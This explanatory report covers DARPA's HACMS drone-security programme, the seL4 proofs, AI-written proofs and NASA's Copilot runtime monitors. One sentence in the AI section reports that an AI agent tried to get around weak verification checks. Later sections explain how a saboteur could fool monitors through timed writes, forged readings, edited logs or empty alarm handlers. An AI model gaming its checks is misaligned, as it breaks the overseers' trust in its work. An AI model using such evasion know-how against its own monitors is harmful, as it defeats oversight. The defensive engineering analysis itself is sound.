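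The programme's main aircraft was Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a 4,700-pound helicopter that can fly itself or carry a pilot. A team led by the avionics maker Rockwell Collins developed its methods on a small quadcopter and then applied them to the helicopter. Rockwell Collins' *Secure Mathematically-Assured Composition of Control Models* (2017) is the final report on the team's project, SMACCM.

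Each aircraft had two computers. The flight computer read the sensors and moved the controls. The mission computer communicated with the ground station, managed the route and the camera, and sent instructions to the flight computer. An attacker who got in through the radio link or the camera therefore had to go through the mission computer to reach the controls.

### What the Red Team could do

Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, who managed the trials for DARPA and describe them in *The HACMS program* (2017), assumed that an attacker would know everything about the aircraft but could not touch it. The Red Team received all the design documents and source code, and had six weeks with the original aircraft before the researchers changed anything. It then attacked the rebuilt versions at the end of each of three 18-month phases.

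| Trial | What the researchers had changed | What the Red Team was allowed to do | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Nothing | Attack the original aircraft for six weeks | Took over the quadcopter in flight and compromised the helicopter |
| Phase 1 | Rewrote most of the quadcopter's software | Attack by radio for six weeks | No break-in |
| Phase 2 | Separated critical software from an untrusted Linux system on both aircraft | Attack by radio, and run any code inside the Linux system, for six weeks | Destroyed the camera software but could not get any further |
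| Phase 3 | Rewrote more of the flight software and added a geofence, which keeps the aircraft inside a set area | Attack by radio or from less critical parts on board | No exploitable flaw in the rebuilt parts |

In the baseline trial, the Red Team made the quadcopter ignore its operator's commands, crashed the operator's computer and took control of the aircraft. *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software*, by Cofer, Gacek and colleagues, reports that the Red Team broke into the helicopter in less than an hour. It got in through configuration and memory errors involving third-party components.

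Phase 2 is the most relevant to tampering. DARPA gave the Red Team full administrator rights on the Linux system, which put the team in the position of a supplier who had delivered sabotaged camera software. The team could do what it liked with the camera, and the exercise tested whether it could affect anything else.

### What the seL4 proofs state

The separation depends on seL4, a microkernel. A kernel is the part of an operating system that has full control of the processor and memory, and a microkernel keeps that part as small as possible. seL4 has about 10,000 lines of C. Device drivers, file systems and a complete copy of Linux run on top of it as ordinary programs with limited rights.

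A program on seL4 can use an object only if it holds a capability for it. A capability is a record, kept by the kernel, that combines a reference to the object with a set of rights. One capability might allow a program to read a block of memory, and another to send messages on a channel. If a data logger has no capability for the memory that holds the target altitude, no instruction in the logger can change that altitude. On NASA's core Flight System, where all applications share one area of memory, a hostile logger could overwrite it.

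*Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, an account by seL4 developers, describes three main results. In simplified form, they are:

| Property | What the proof states |
|---|---|
| Functional correctness | Everything the kernel's C code can do is something its specification allows |
| Integrity | If a component has no permission to change some data, the data stay the same whatever the component does |
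| Confidentiality | If two runs differ only in data that a component may not read, the component observes the same thing in both |

Functional correctness rules out the kernel bugs, such as buffer overflows, that attackers commonly use to escape from a restricted program. Integrity would offer little protection if a component could give itself new permissions, so a further theorem shows that no component ever gains more authority than the original access policy allows. Confidentiality, like robust cleanness for diesel cars, is defined by comparing two runs. Translation validation extends the results from the C code to the binary for one family of ARM processors.

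### What the proofs assume

The proofs assume that the hardware works as its manual describes. An attack called Rowhammer breaks that assumption by reading the same memory cells so often that neighbouring cells change value. The confidentiality proof also leaves out timing, so information about one component might still leak to another through the time an operation takes.

Another gap is that a network card or camera controller can often write to memory without going through the processor, so a hostile driver could use it to overwrite the kernel. Many computers have a hardware unit that limits which memory each device can reach. Rockwell Collins reports that the team included this unit in its specifications of seL4 for ARM and Intel processors, but not in the verification.

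The permissions also have to be correct. A system of this size has tens of thousands of kernel objects and capabilities, too many to set up reliably by hand. A tool called CAmkES generates them from a diagram of components and connections, and proves that the resulting permissions match the diagram. Another program puts those permissions in place at start-up. The developers had proved a detailed model of that program correct, but not yet its code.

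The helicopter's seL4 kernel did not have the full set of proofs. Boeing replaced the helicopter's old processor with an Intel Core i7, because seL4 needed hardware support for running Linux in isolation. About half the kernel's code differed between the ARM and Intel versions, and in 2017 the proof linking the Intel version's design to its C code still contained open assumptions. DARPA's *HACMS*, a case study of the programme, states that the attackers were "mathematically guaranteed to remain stuck" in their part of the helicopter's computer, but this was not yet true of the kernel that flew.

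The seL4 proofs have since become more complete. Proofcraft (2026), a company that works on seL4 verification, announced in August 2026 that it had finished the confidentiality proof for 64-bit ARM processors, the last of the security proofs for the C code on those processors. In June it had finished verifying a RISC-V version of seL4 that also controls how much processor time each component can use.

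### Rebuilding the mission computer

The original mission software was a single program of about 87,000 lines of C++ running on Linux. Boeing's engineers did not rewrite it all. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* compares their method to strengthening an old building against earthquakes:

1. They moved the whole program, together with Linux, into a virtual machine on top of seL4. A virtual machine is a software environment that behaves like a separate computer. This step added no security by itself, since everything was still in one place.
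2. They split the program into parts and gave each part its own area of memory.
3. They rewrote the most critical parts to run directly on seL4, without Linux.

The final version had five main parts:

| Part | What it does | How the engineers built it |
|---|---|---|
| Authentication | Rejects messages that do not come from an authorised ground station | New code in Ivory |
| Authority manager | Checks whether that station may give that kind of command | New code in Ivory |
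| Flight module | Handles routes, enforces the geofence and instructs the flight computer | Old code rewritten in Ivory |
| Camera module | Controls the camera | Mostly old code, in its own Linux virtual machine |
| Data logger | Records the flight | Old code, in its own Linux virtual machine |

The company Galois designed the programming language Ivory for this kind of work. Ivory produces C code but does not let programmers write the operations that most often cause memory errors in C. For example, if a program tries to read item 7 in a list of five, numbered from 0, Ivory wraps round to the start of the list and returns item 2 instead of reading beyond the end. This prevents an attacker from reaching other memory, although the program may then calculate with the wrong value.

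Like Astrée's proofs, Ivory's guarantees do not protect against a dishonest programmer. The team had no formal proof that Ivory's compiler always produced safe C, so it relied on inspection, testing and the compiler's simplicity.

### Proving who can command the helicopter

The ground station and the helicopter use a NATO protocol with five levels of authority. A station with level 3 can control the camera, for example, and one with level 4 can also navigate. The Red Team's baseline attack had shown that the original helicopter had no way to authenticate commands and needed one.

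The engineers described the new design in an architecture model, which lists the components, the connections between them and a contract for each component's inputs and outputs. A tool called AGREE then tries to prove properties of the whole system from the contracts. In simplified form, the argument for navigation commands is:

- Authentication forwards a message only if it decrypts correctly and comes from an authorised station.
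- The authority manager forwards a navigation command only if the station that sent it has level 4.
- The flight module can receive commands only from the authority manager, which can receive them only from authentication.
- Therefore, any navigation command that reaches the flight module came from an authorised station with level 4.

The contracts specify what the two components guarantee. seL4 enforces the connections defined in the architecture model while the system runs. Without that enforcement, a compromised camera module might write a command straight into the flight module's memory and bypass both checks.

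For the quadcopter, the researchers also proved that the software drops every unauthenticated or malformed message, and that any valid message it receives eventually affects the motors. The second property matters because a program that dropped every message would satisfy the first. Neither covers jamming, which stops messages from arriving.

AGREE does not check that a component's code fulfils its contract. Developers have to show that separately, by testing or model checking. If a programmer at Boeing had made the authentication component accept any message after 4,000 hours, the proof about navigation commands would still have succeeded, because it depends only on the contract.

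Errors can also arise where separately generated pieces of code meet. In one case that Rockwell Collins describes, Ivory's code treated a text buffer as 300 bytes long, but another tool had generated a definition that made it 67 bytes. When the Ivory code cleared the buffer, it overwrote nearby memory, including the address where the program was supposed to continue. The program crashed because of the kind of memory error that Ivory was meant to prevent.

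The flight computer had much less protection. Its processor could not run seL4, so it kept VxWorks, a commercial operating system without a comparable proof. Boeing used Ivory to rewrite the code for following routes and handling inputs and outputs, but left the innermost control loop in its original C. The team considered this acceptable because outsiders could reach the flight computer only through the mission computer. None of these defences would have stopped someone who sabotaged the inner loop directly.

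### One intrusion, before and after

On 9 February 2017, the helicopter took off from Boeing's site in Mesa, Arizona, with a safety pilot on board who could take over at any time. The engineers planned one flight with the old software and one with the new. The Red Team had disguised a Raspberry Pi Zero, a computer about the size of a stick of chewing gum, as an ordinary maintenance device. It went into the USB socket normally used for the flight data stick.

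The device posed as a keyboard and typed commands into the mission computer. McKenna (2017), in *Rockwell Collins-Led Team Demos Ability to Guard Flight Control Software From Attack*, reports how the project's leader, Darren Cofer, explained the attack:

| Step | Old software | New software |
|---|---|---|
| The device types its commands | They install a virus in the data logger | They install a virus in the data logger |
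| The virus tries to spread | It reaches the camera software, because nothing separates the two | It stays inside the logger's virtual machine |
| The virus tells the camera to fold away | The camera obeys | The command never reaches the camera |
| Effect on the flight | The helicopter loses the camera's guidance and has to abandon its mission | The mission continues |

The new software stopped the virus from spreading but did not detect it. seL4 enforces permissions and does not check whether a program behaves as its owner intended. The infected logger could have kept running for months and recorded false data about every flight. An identity check on the logger's software might have revealed the virus, as might a monitor that compared the logger's records with another source.

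The researchers ran a similar comparison with the quadcopter two months later. The attackers entered the camera's Linux system over an unprotected Wi-Fi link. In a deliberately vulnerable version, they reached memory outside the virtual machine, replaced the encryption keys and landed the aircraft in "hostile territory". In the secured version, they found only blank memory where the keys had been. They then started a program that copies itself until it overwhelms the computer. Linux crashed and the camera stopped, but the operator still had control and restarted the virtual machine within seconds.

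### Hostile data on a permitted channel

Isolation cannot prevent a component from misusing a connection it is supposed to have. The helicopter has a mode in which it circles whatever point on the ground the camera is pointed at, so the camera module must be able to send coordinates to the flight module. For the second attack in February 2017, Boeing altered the camera module so that it sent the coordinates of a mountain just outside the permitted area when this mode was switched on. This simulated sabotage by a camera supplier.

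seL4 let the false coordinates through, as it should have. The geofence was there to stop the helicopter. It was a simple rectangle, and the flight module repeatedly compared the helicopter's position and velocity with its edges. If the helicopter was about to cross one, the module made it circle inside the area instead. Cofer and colleagues report that the upgraded software defeated both this attack and the USB virus.

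The geofence was a runtime monitor with a safe response. Isolation kept the camera module from switching the monitor off but still let false data through, and the monitor limited the harm that data could do. But if Boeing had chosen a false point inside the rectangle, the helicopter would have flown to the wrong place without breaking any rule.

### "Yet to be successfully hacked"

DARPA writes that the system "has yet to be successfully hacked" and that attackers in a challenge at the hacker conference DEF CON also failed to break into the quadcopter. Nothing published contradicts this for the parts that the researchers rebuilt, but the claim is narrower than it sounds.

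The Red Team did destroy the camera software, and the virus did infect the data logger. "Hacked" here has to mean that the attackers took over or disrupted functions needed for flight. The trials also left out several ways of doing that:

- Physical access and attacks on hardware were outside the programme's threat model, apart from the staged USB attack.
- Radio jamming was out of scope, because no software can guarantee that a message arrives.
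- The researchers assumed that any command from an authorised user was legitimate, even one to crash the aircraft. They saw no straightforward defence against someone who had taken over that user's identity.
- None of the published accounts describes an attack with false GPS signals or other forged flight-sensor readings.

The number of trials was small. If the assessments after the three phases had been independent attempts on the same design, three failed attacks in a row would still be consistent, at 95% confidence, with a chance of up to 63% that the next attack would succeed. The trials were not independent, because the researchers used the Red Team's findings to improve the next version. That is a sensible way to build an aircraft, but it makes the results harder to treat as a measurement of its security.

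Almost all the evidence comes from DARPA, which paid for the work, and from the companies and researchers who did it. Cofer and colleagues quote the final report, in which the Red Team found the aircraft resilient against "most forms of attack" and identified no memory corruption or failure of isolation in the verified components. DARPA's case study leaves out the qualification "most". DARPA also describes the Red Team trying to break out during a flight with two test pilots on board, but the developers describe one safety pilot and two prepared attacks, one of which Boeing wrote.

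The improvement was still large. Attackers who had needed less than an hour to compromise the original helicopter failed to compromise the hardened version in six weeks, even with the source code and administrator rights on the same computer. It is unclear how well the design would hold up against better-equipped attackers. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that AI can now easily find and exploit software bugs, and the Red Team worked long before that was possible.

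### Eleven person-years for 10,000 lines

Fisher and colleagues report that the seL4 team spent two person-years designing and writing the kernel, 11 proving it correct, and another nine improving their tools. The original proof has about 480,000 lines, or 48 for every line of C.

At that rate, a full proof of the helicopter's original 87,000-line mission program would have taken about 96 person-years. The estimate is rough because the effort depends heavily on the kind of program. CompCert, the proved C compiler, took only three person-years, partly because a compiler's correct behavior is easy to state and each stage of the translation can have its own proof. A kernel needs a much longer specification, and its parts depend on one another.

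The HACMS engineers kept costs down by proving the kernel once and using it to contain unproved code. Most of the new helicopter software had no proof of full functional correctness. Ivory ruled out many memory errors automatically, and the camera module and data logger needed only enough changes to run in their virtual machines. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* claims that such systems can cost less than traditional testing. That may be true for a manufacturer that gets seL4 and its proofs for free, but developing the kernel also cost money.

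The approach has practical drawbacks too. Recompiling the helicopter's software could take more than 20 minutes, and engineers had to trace faults through several layers of generated code. They also had to find people with the right skills, and a 2006 study estimated that the world had fewer than 5,000 experts in formal methods.

Speed was less of a problem. seL4 took 227 processor cycles to send a message between programs, compared with 206 for a similar unverified kernel, and the helicopter's safety pilot noticed no difference in how it flew.

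### CASE: adding attestation and monitors

HACMS did not protect against an attacker who took over an authorised ground station, since commands from that station would still pass authentication. DARPA's next programme in this area, Cyber Assured Systems Engineering (CASE), addressed part of that problem. By then Rockwell Collins had become part of Collins Aerospace, whose team built a set of tools called BriefCASE.

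BriefCASE works on the architecture model. When an engineer identifies a weakness, the tool can insert a standard defence and update the model's connections and contracts to match. For a drone that receives orders from a ground station, an engineer might add:

- an attestation gate, which blocks messages from a ground station until it has supplied signed evidence that its software is the approved version;
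- a filter, which drops messages that are malformed or contain impossible values;
- a runtime monitor, which raises an alert if, for example, a route planner produces a route through a forbidden area;
- a virtual machine to contain software that the engineer does not trust.

The tools can generate the filters and monitors from their specifications and compile them with CakeML, a compiler that has been proved correct. seL4 then prevents other components from bypassing them.

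These additions let the design detect some tampering as well as contain it. Attestation would reveal that malware had replaced the ground station's software, but not that an intruder was using the approved software with a stolen password. The monitor might catch the intruder's orders if they broke a stated rule, but an order to fly to the wrong place inside the permitted area would pass both checks.

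### PROVERS, INSPECTA and the Reaper

DARPA's current programme, PROVERS, aims to let ordinary engineers create these proofs and update them as the software changes. Collins leads one of its teams, INSPECTA. Cofer (2025) reports in *Integration of seL4 in a Flight Vehicle Mission System* that the team ran Collins's existing software for groups of drones, unchanged, in a virtual machine on seL4. The software completed a simulated surveillance mission and flew the same way as in an earlier flight.

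That was an early step. The drone software normally needs several processor cores, but seL4's multicore support was still under development, so two of the drone applications had to run on a separate simulation computer. All the software on the seL4 board ran in one virtual machine, as in the first stage of the helicopter's rebuild. The kernel can restrict what goes in and out of a virtual machine, but it cannot protect one part of the software inside from another. The team planned to add a firewall, a file-system check and a behaviour monitor.

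The US Air Force is trying similar methods on a drone already in service. DARPA's *Accelerating cyber resilience* (17 June 2025) announced that the MQ-9 Reaper, made by General Atomics, would be the first weapon system in a set of projects lasting about 24 months each. DARPA was also working with the Army, the Navy and NASA on other projects. The tools are meant to analyse the Reaper's existing source code, build models of its behaviour and produce evidence for certification. Testing a typical software upgrade for such systems can take 12 to 18 months, and the Air Force hopes to check more of the code while engineers are still writing it.

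The projects are supposed to measure the cost, time and expertise required, as well as the gain in security. Those figures would be more useful than another demonstration, because HACMS had already shown that the approach could work on a research aircraft. The Reaper is also a harder case because it already has code, and Fisher and colleagues advise against verifying existing code, since programmers who write code and proof together can choose a design that is easier to prove.

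### What AI has done to the cost of proof

Language models have made proofs much easier to write. In early work on seL4, GPT-4 proved only about 20% of one set of theorems from the project. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification*, presented in 2026, describes a system that combines a specially trained model with conventional proof tools and proves up to 77.6% of the theorems in another seL4 benchmark. The two sets differ, so the figures do not measure progress exactly. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, also from 2026, found that general coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex could do better than purpose-built systems, without human help.

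In October 2026, Anthropic and the verification company Theorem used Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The proofs apply to the compiled code, so they do not depend on trusting the compiler. They total 180 million lines, about 375 times the length of seL4's original proof (Smith, 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source Libraries*). Length is a poor measure of difficulty, especially for machine-written proofs, and a security property is usually much easier to prove than full functional correctness. Even so, verifying that many libraries by hand would have been infeasible.

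In one project, AI agents wrote and verified security software in SPARK, a programming language designed for proof, and their work passed 49,280 separate proof checks. Supervising the agents took roughly 20 to 40 times less human effort than comparable verification by hand would have. The same saving would reduce seL4's 11 person-years to between three and seven person-months, but that is probably too optimistic, because much of the SPARK work proved only the absence of runtime errors. The developers also used tests and specification reviews to find some defects that the proofs had missed, and an agent tried to get around the checks where they were weak.

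The INSPECTA team has also used AI to write contracts. Tahat, Hardin and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Natural Language Requirements to Verified Implementations for Model-Based Systems Engineering*, tested this on the temperature controller of an infant incubator, a standard teaching example with 37 pages of requirements. A general coding model ran for more than 33 minutes and processed about 19 million tokens (short pieces of text) without finishing a contract. It produced more than 40 after the researchers gave it reusable rules drawn from verified examples and let it use the verifier's error messages to correct its work. In another test, it took less than 20 minutes to repair the controller's code so that every check passed.

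As proofs become easier to produce, more of the work is deciding what to prove. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that specifications, models and assumptions are now the bottleneck. Their company sells verification services and so has an interest in this claim, but the helicopter's geofence supports it. Boeing checked each route against the fence when the ground station uploaded it, and checked the helicopter's position during the flight. If an AI had written a contract that mentioned only uploaded routes, the code could have satisfied it and still let the sabotaged camera lead the helicopter across the boundary.

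## NASA's Copilot: monitors generated from a specification

The geofence on Boeing's helicopter was a runtime monitor that engineers wrote for one aircraft. Copilot, an open-source tool that NASA and the company Galois began developing in 2008, generates monitors from specifications. An engineer states a rule about the aircraft in a few lines, and Copilot translates it into C code that checks the rule during flight. NASA has used Copilot on experimental drones and rovers.

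These monitors can catch sabotage even if nobody has found what triggers it, but a saboteur can also attack a monitor by altering the data it reads, the code Copilot generates for it or the response to its alarms.

### Rules about streams

According to *Copilot* (Pike, Wegmann and colleagues, 2011), a monitor on an aircraft must not change the behaviour or timing of the software it monitors, must not force the developer through an expensive recertification, and must fit within the size, weight and power that the aircraft can spare. Many monitoring tools insert checks throughout the program, which changes its timing and its certified code. Copilot leaves the program unchanged and reads its variables at fixed intervals.

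*Copilot 3* (Perez, Dedden and Goodloe, 2020) describes the specification language, in which everything is a stream, an endless sequence with one value for each sample. Some streams, such as the measured altitude, come from the flight software. The engineer builds others with ordinary arithmetic and logic, which Copilot applies sample by sample. If `altitude` is 157, 153, 149, then `altitude < 150` is false, false, true. Two more operations shift a stream in time. `++` puts fixed values at the front, which delays the rest, and `drop` removes values from the front.

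A trigger pairs a true-or-false stream with a C function, which the monitor calls whenever the stream is true. The engineer therefore defines the stream to be true when the rule is violated.

### A low-altitude descent alarm

Suppose the rule is that once an aircraft has been below 150 metres (about 500 feet) for three successive samples, it must not descend faster than 2.5 metres per second. Without the type declarations, the Copilot specification is:

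`low = altitude < 150`

`past = [False, False] ++ low`

`trigger "sinking" (past && drop 1 past && low && descent > 2.5) [arg altitude]`

The stream `past` runs two samples behind `low`, so its current value shows whether the aircraft was low two samples ago, and `drop 1 past` shows whether it was low one sample ago. If the aircraft was low in all three samples and is now descending too fast, the last line calls the function `sinking` with the altitude.

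Suppose the monitor takes one sample a second while the aircraft descends at 4 metres per second:

| Sample | Altitude (m) | Descent (m/s) | Low two samples ago | Low one sample ago | Low now | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 157 | 4 | No | No | No | No |
| 2 | 153 | 4 | No | No | No | No |
| 3 | 149 | 4 | No | No | Yes | No |
| 4 | 145 | 4 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| 5 | 141 | 4 | Yes | Yes | Yes | **Yes** |
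| 6 | 138 | 2 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The alarm sounds at the fifth sample, when the aircraft is 9 metres below the threshold. By the sixth, the descent has slowed and the alarm stops.

The generated C code stores `past` in a ring buffer, which here is an array of two values and an index that marks the older one. At each sample the code tests the condition, calls `sinking` if it is true, overwrites the older value with the latest result and moves the index. The buffer never grows during the flight, and the code contains no loops, so engineers can work out in advance how long a step may take. If someone wrote `drop 3 past`, the rule would depend on the next second's altitude, and Copilot would not compile it.

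On NASA's core Flight System, the monitor usually runs as a separate application. This application subscribes to messages from other applications, copies the values it needs into the monitor's variables and runs the monitor for one step. Engineers used to write this connecting code by hand. Because a mistake in it could endanger the whole mission, a tool called Ogma now generates it, as Goodloe, Scott and Perez (2024) describe in *An Assured Open-Source Framework for Runtime Verification*.

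Like a proof that the command stays within its limits, this monitor would miss sabotage that made the aircraft descend at a constant 2.5 metres per second. The aircraft would hit the ground a minute after passing 150 metres.

### What a finite record can settle

If the data are true, an alarm means the rule has certainly been violated, because nothing that happens later can undo the violation. The absence of an alarm is much weaker evidence that the rule holds. *Towards Partial Monitoring* (2021) explains that for a rule of the form "this never happens", a monitor can report only "violated" or "inconclusive". Only an endless record could show that the rule always holds. If sabotage takes effect only after 4,000 hours of service, the monitor will have nothing to report before then.

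A monitor can confirm other rules but never refute them. For example, if the rule is that the aircraft eventually reaches its target altitude, an aircraft that hasn't reached it yet still might. Some rules can be neither confirmed nor refuted. *An Operational Guide to Monitorability* (2019) gives the example of a rule that an event must keep recurring forever.

Engineers can usually avoid the problem by adding a deadline. In ROSACE, for example, the aircraft must settle at a new vertical speed within ten seconds, so it has definitely failed the requirement if it has not settled by then. Copilot's versions of "always" and "eventually" therefore cover a fixed number of samples. At 50 samples a second, ten seconds is 500 samples, and the monitor may have to wait for the last of them before reporting a failure.

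The lecture notes *Runtime Verification* (2026) define a property as monitorable if, whatever has happened so far, some possible continuation would determine whether the property holds. That continuation may not occur during the actual flight, so a monitor can run from take-off to landing without reaching a verdict on a monitorable property.

### Sampling, delay and false alarms

The descent alarm waits for three low readings in a row because a single reading might be wrong. Suppose that during a normal descent from cruising height, one altitude reading in 1,000 is falsely low. A monitor that reacted to a single reading would raise a false alarm about every 17 minutes. If the errors are independent, the probability of three in a row is one in a billion, or about one false alarm in 32 years of continuous descent. But a stuck altimeter or an attacker who forges the readings can easily produce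 three in a row. Waiting for the extra readings also delays every genuine alarm by two seconds.

Sampling faster shortens the delay but weakens the filter. At 50 samples a second, three samples span only 0.04 seconds, and one brief disturbance could corrupt them all. Copilot counts samples rather than seconds, so the meaning of the rule depends on the sampling rate. Someone who slowed the monitor to one sample a minute would delay the alarm by two minutes without changing the specification, and that may be too late.

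A monitor can also miss what happens between samples. Pike, Goodloe and colleagues (2010), in *Copilot*, the paper that introduced the tool, give the example of a variable that must repeat the pattern 0, 1, 1:

| Actual values | Sampling error | Values the monitor reads | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1 (correct) | Skips a value | 0, 1, 1, 1, 1 | False alarm |
| 0, 1, 0, 1, 1 (wrong) | Reads a value twice | 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1 | Missed violation |

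Copilot's developers argue that sampling is sound enough if the monitor and the program share a clock and a fixed schedule. A bad sequence of sampled values then always means a fault in the program, the monitor or their timing. A violation can still go unnoticed if the program departs from its schedule but happens to hold the right values whenever the monitor reads them.

That is unlikely to happen by accident, but a saboteur could arrange it. If the monitor reads altitude hold's command once a second, tampered code could write a harmless value in that one cycle and a dive command in the other 49. Checking the aircraft's measured descent rate defeats this trick, because an aircraft cannot change its descent rate that quickly.

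Even a correct alarm may come after the harm is done, as Fisman and Sudit (2025) point out in *Runtime Consultants*. One remedy is to predict. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* describes a Copilot monitor that warns when a drone is about to come too close to another aircraft. One of its calculations is the time until the two are closest horizontally:

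`t = −(s · v) / (v · v)`

Here s is their relative position and v their relative velocity. If another aircraft is 6,000 metres ahead and 300 metres to one side, and the gap ahead is closing at 150 metres per second, t is 40 seconds and the two will pass 300 metres apart. The monitor can warn the drone while the other aircraft is still far away. But the calculation assumes that both fly straight on, so it raises a false alarm if the other pilot was about to turn. Setting the monitor to look further ahead gives earlier warnings but also more false alarms.

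Fisman and Sudit propose a "runtime consultant", which recommends the next action at each step instead of waiting for a violation. Their work is mathematical and assumes that a controller can and will follow the advice.

An attacker may also want to cause false alarms. Goodloe warns in *Challenges in High-Assurance Runtime Verification* that an attacker who can provoke a violation can use the monitor's response to cause a denial of service. For example, if an alarm makes a drone land immediately, an attacker can bring it down by forging a few altitude readings.

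### Why the monitor's compiler needs a proof

If a regulator accepts an altitude-hold function partly because a monitor will catch its failures, the safety argument depends on the monitor's C code, which few people will ever read closely. In one of the 2011 projects, Copilot generated nearly 4,000 lines of C from a specification of about 200 lines. If Copilot's compiler made a mistake, the monitor might fail to raise an alarm when it should. It could also write past the end of a ring buffer and corrupt the flight software it shares memory with.

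Earlier versions of Copilot relied on random testing and on comparing the output of two code generators, which could agree even if both were wrong.

CopilotVerifier instead proves that the generated code matches the specification. Scott, Dodds and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Experience Report)*, and the extended report followed in July 2026. Like the check on seL4's binary, it uses translation validation, so it produces a separate proof for each monitor.

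The verifier proves that, for any inputs and at every sample, the specification and the C code call the same trigger functions with the same arguments. By default, it also checks that the C code never does anything the language leaves undefined, such as reading outside an array.

The method is called bisimulation. It shows that two systems start in matching states and that every step takes them to matching states again. For a stream with a ring buffer of length k, the states match at sample n if:

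`stream value at n + i = buffer[(index + i) mod k], for every i from 0 to k − 1`

For the descent alarm k is 2, and the proof goes as follows:

1. At the start, the stream `past` begins with False, False, and so does the buffer. The states match.
2. Now take any later sample at which they match. Call the two stored values a and b, the new altitude h and the new descent rate d, without fixing any of them. One step of the specification leaves b and `h < 150` as the next two values of `past`. One step of the C code overwrites a with `h < 150` and moves the index, so the buffer also reads b, `h < 150`. The states still match.
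3. During that step, both versions call `sinking` exactly when a, b and `h < 150` are all true and d is above 2.5, and both pass it h.

Since the states match at the start and every step preserves the match, the two versions agree for a flight of any length. If someone had tampered with Copilot's compiler to make the alarm stop working after 4,000 hours, step 3 would fail because the C code would have an extra condition.

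The verifier does this automatically. Clang, a widely used C compiler, first turns the C code into an intermediate form. Another tool runs that form symbolically, and a solver searches for values that would make the code and the specification differ. In one small example, a thermostat averages five temperature readings and turns the heating on below 18 °C and off above 21 °C. The solver had to prove five statements about the program's starting state and 44 about a single step. Of the 44, ten compared stored values, four compared triggers and 30 checked that the code never accessed memory outside an array.

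### Bugs found, and what still needs trust

The developers tried CopilotVerifier on all the examples in Copilot's test suite and found bugs in Copilot itself. They cite eight bug reports from 2021 and 2022, all of which the Copilot team has fixed. Some bugs made the generated C code read beyond the end of a buffer. Another made it compute the sign of zero as 1, where the specification gave 0, so a monitor that used the sign of the vertical speed would have treated level flight as a climb. The developers think random testing would probably have missed some of the memory errors.

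The verifier now succeeds on the whole test suite and on two aerospace examples: the collision monitor, whose main statement the solver proved in less than a second, and the mode-change monitors that flew on NASA's research drones. The developers finished the project in just under a year, mostly by building on existing tools, and the verifier has only 1,854 lines of code. The job was easier than verifying a general C compiler because Copilot generates simple code.

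The proof leaves several things to trust:

- **The rest of the compilation.** The verifier checks Clang's intermediate form with optimisation turned off. Engineers may turn it on for the version that flies, or use another compiler. A compiler with Thompson's backdoor could still sabotage the binary.
- **The models.** The solver and the tools that describe the meaning of Copilot and of Clang's output must be right. For decimal arithmetic, the verifier normally checks only that both versions apply the same operations in the same order.
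- **The engineer's assumptions.** If a sum might overflow, the engineer can declare that an input always stays below a certain value. The verifier accepts this without proof, so a false declaration removes cases from the check.
- **The response.** Engineers write functions such as `sinking` by hand. The verifier assumes that they don't interfere with the monitor's memory, and it doesn't check what they do.

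The last of these is an easy target for a saboteur. If the `sinking` function is empty, a verified monitor will still call it at the right moment, but the call will do nothing.

The theorem also has a gap that matters more for sabotage than for mistakes. It compares only the two versions' triggers, arguments and crashes. If a tampered compiler added an instruction that changed an unrelated variable in the flight software, the triggers would be the same, and the theorem as stated would still hold. A separate check on which variables the monitor may write would close this gap.

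### Evidence for an auditor

Under DO-333, the aviation supplement on formal verification, an applicant could treat the Copilot specification as a detailed software requirement. CopilotVerifier's proof would then be evidence that the C code complies with that requirement, subject to the supplement's conditions on assumptions and testing.

A file of solver queries is of little use to an auditor, so CopilotVerifier can print each statement it proves with a short explanation, such as "this stream value equals this buffer value". The developers suggest arranging these in a diagram with the main claim at the top, the supporting claims below it, and the evidence at the bottom. The diagram also lists the assumptions, which should help against sabotage because a colleague is more likely to question a false assumption there than one buried in a specification file.

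Checking whether the rule is the right one is a separate task. Copilot lets engineers run a specification on sample data before they generate any code, and prove simple facts about it. For the descent alarm, they might prove that it never sounds while the aircraft is climbing.

NASA wants the proof partly because of its own software rules. Goodloe and colleagues explain that monitors used to protect drone flights must meet the agency's requirements for Class C software, while Copilot itself is developed under the less demanding rules for Class D. The evidence about each monitor has to make up for Copilot's lower classification. Civil certification is further away. In 2020, Perez and colleagues wrote that there were no plans to take Copilot through the FAA's qualification process, and the 2026 report describes ongoing work to make the evidence acceptable to auditors.

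### Monitoring the path through the program

A Copilot monitor of this kind checks what the aircraft does, but other monitors check how the program runs. They use a control-flow graph, which shows the program's blocks of instructions and the permitted jumps between them, and raise an alarm if the processor takes a jump that is not in the graph.

Sachenbacher, Leucker and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Model-based Run-time Cybersecurity*, published in August, show how an intruder might deceive such a monitor. Their example is a login service on an industrial gateway. A normal login checks a password and then a second factor before it creates a session. The intruder exploits a memory error to run code of their own:

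| | Steps after the service has received and read the request |
|---|---|
| What the processor did | Recognised a maintenance request, wrote to the log, decoded the intruder's data, ran the intruder's code, falsified the monitoring records, created a session |
| What the software monitor recorded | Recognised a maintenance request, wrote to the log, verified a maintenance token, refused the request; then a session appeared without a complete login record |
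| What a hardware monitor recorded | The same steps as the processor |

The software monitor ran on the system the intruder had taken over, so the intruder could edit its records. Something still looked odd, but the defender would probably blame a logging fault or a misconfigured maintenance function. The hardware record showed a forbidden jump from the log-writing block to unknown code, and a session with no second-factor check. The mismatch between the two records is also a sign of tampering.

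The example is invented, and Sachenbacher and colleagues have not yet joined the parts of their system, so there are no detection rates. But the example shows why the monitor's evidence must come from a source the intruder does not control.

For altitude hold, the two kinds of monitor would catch different changes. The table assumes that both are working and receive true data:

| Change to the program in memory | Monitor of behaviour | Monitor of execution |
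|---|---|---|
| A jump to new code that commands a dive | Alarm once the descent breaks a rule | Alarm at the jump, possibly before the aircraft moves |
| A jump to new code that only copies flight data | No alarm | Alarm at the jump |
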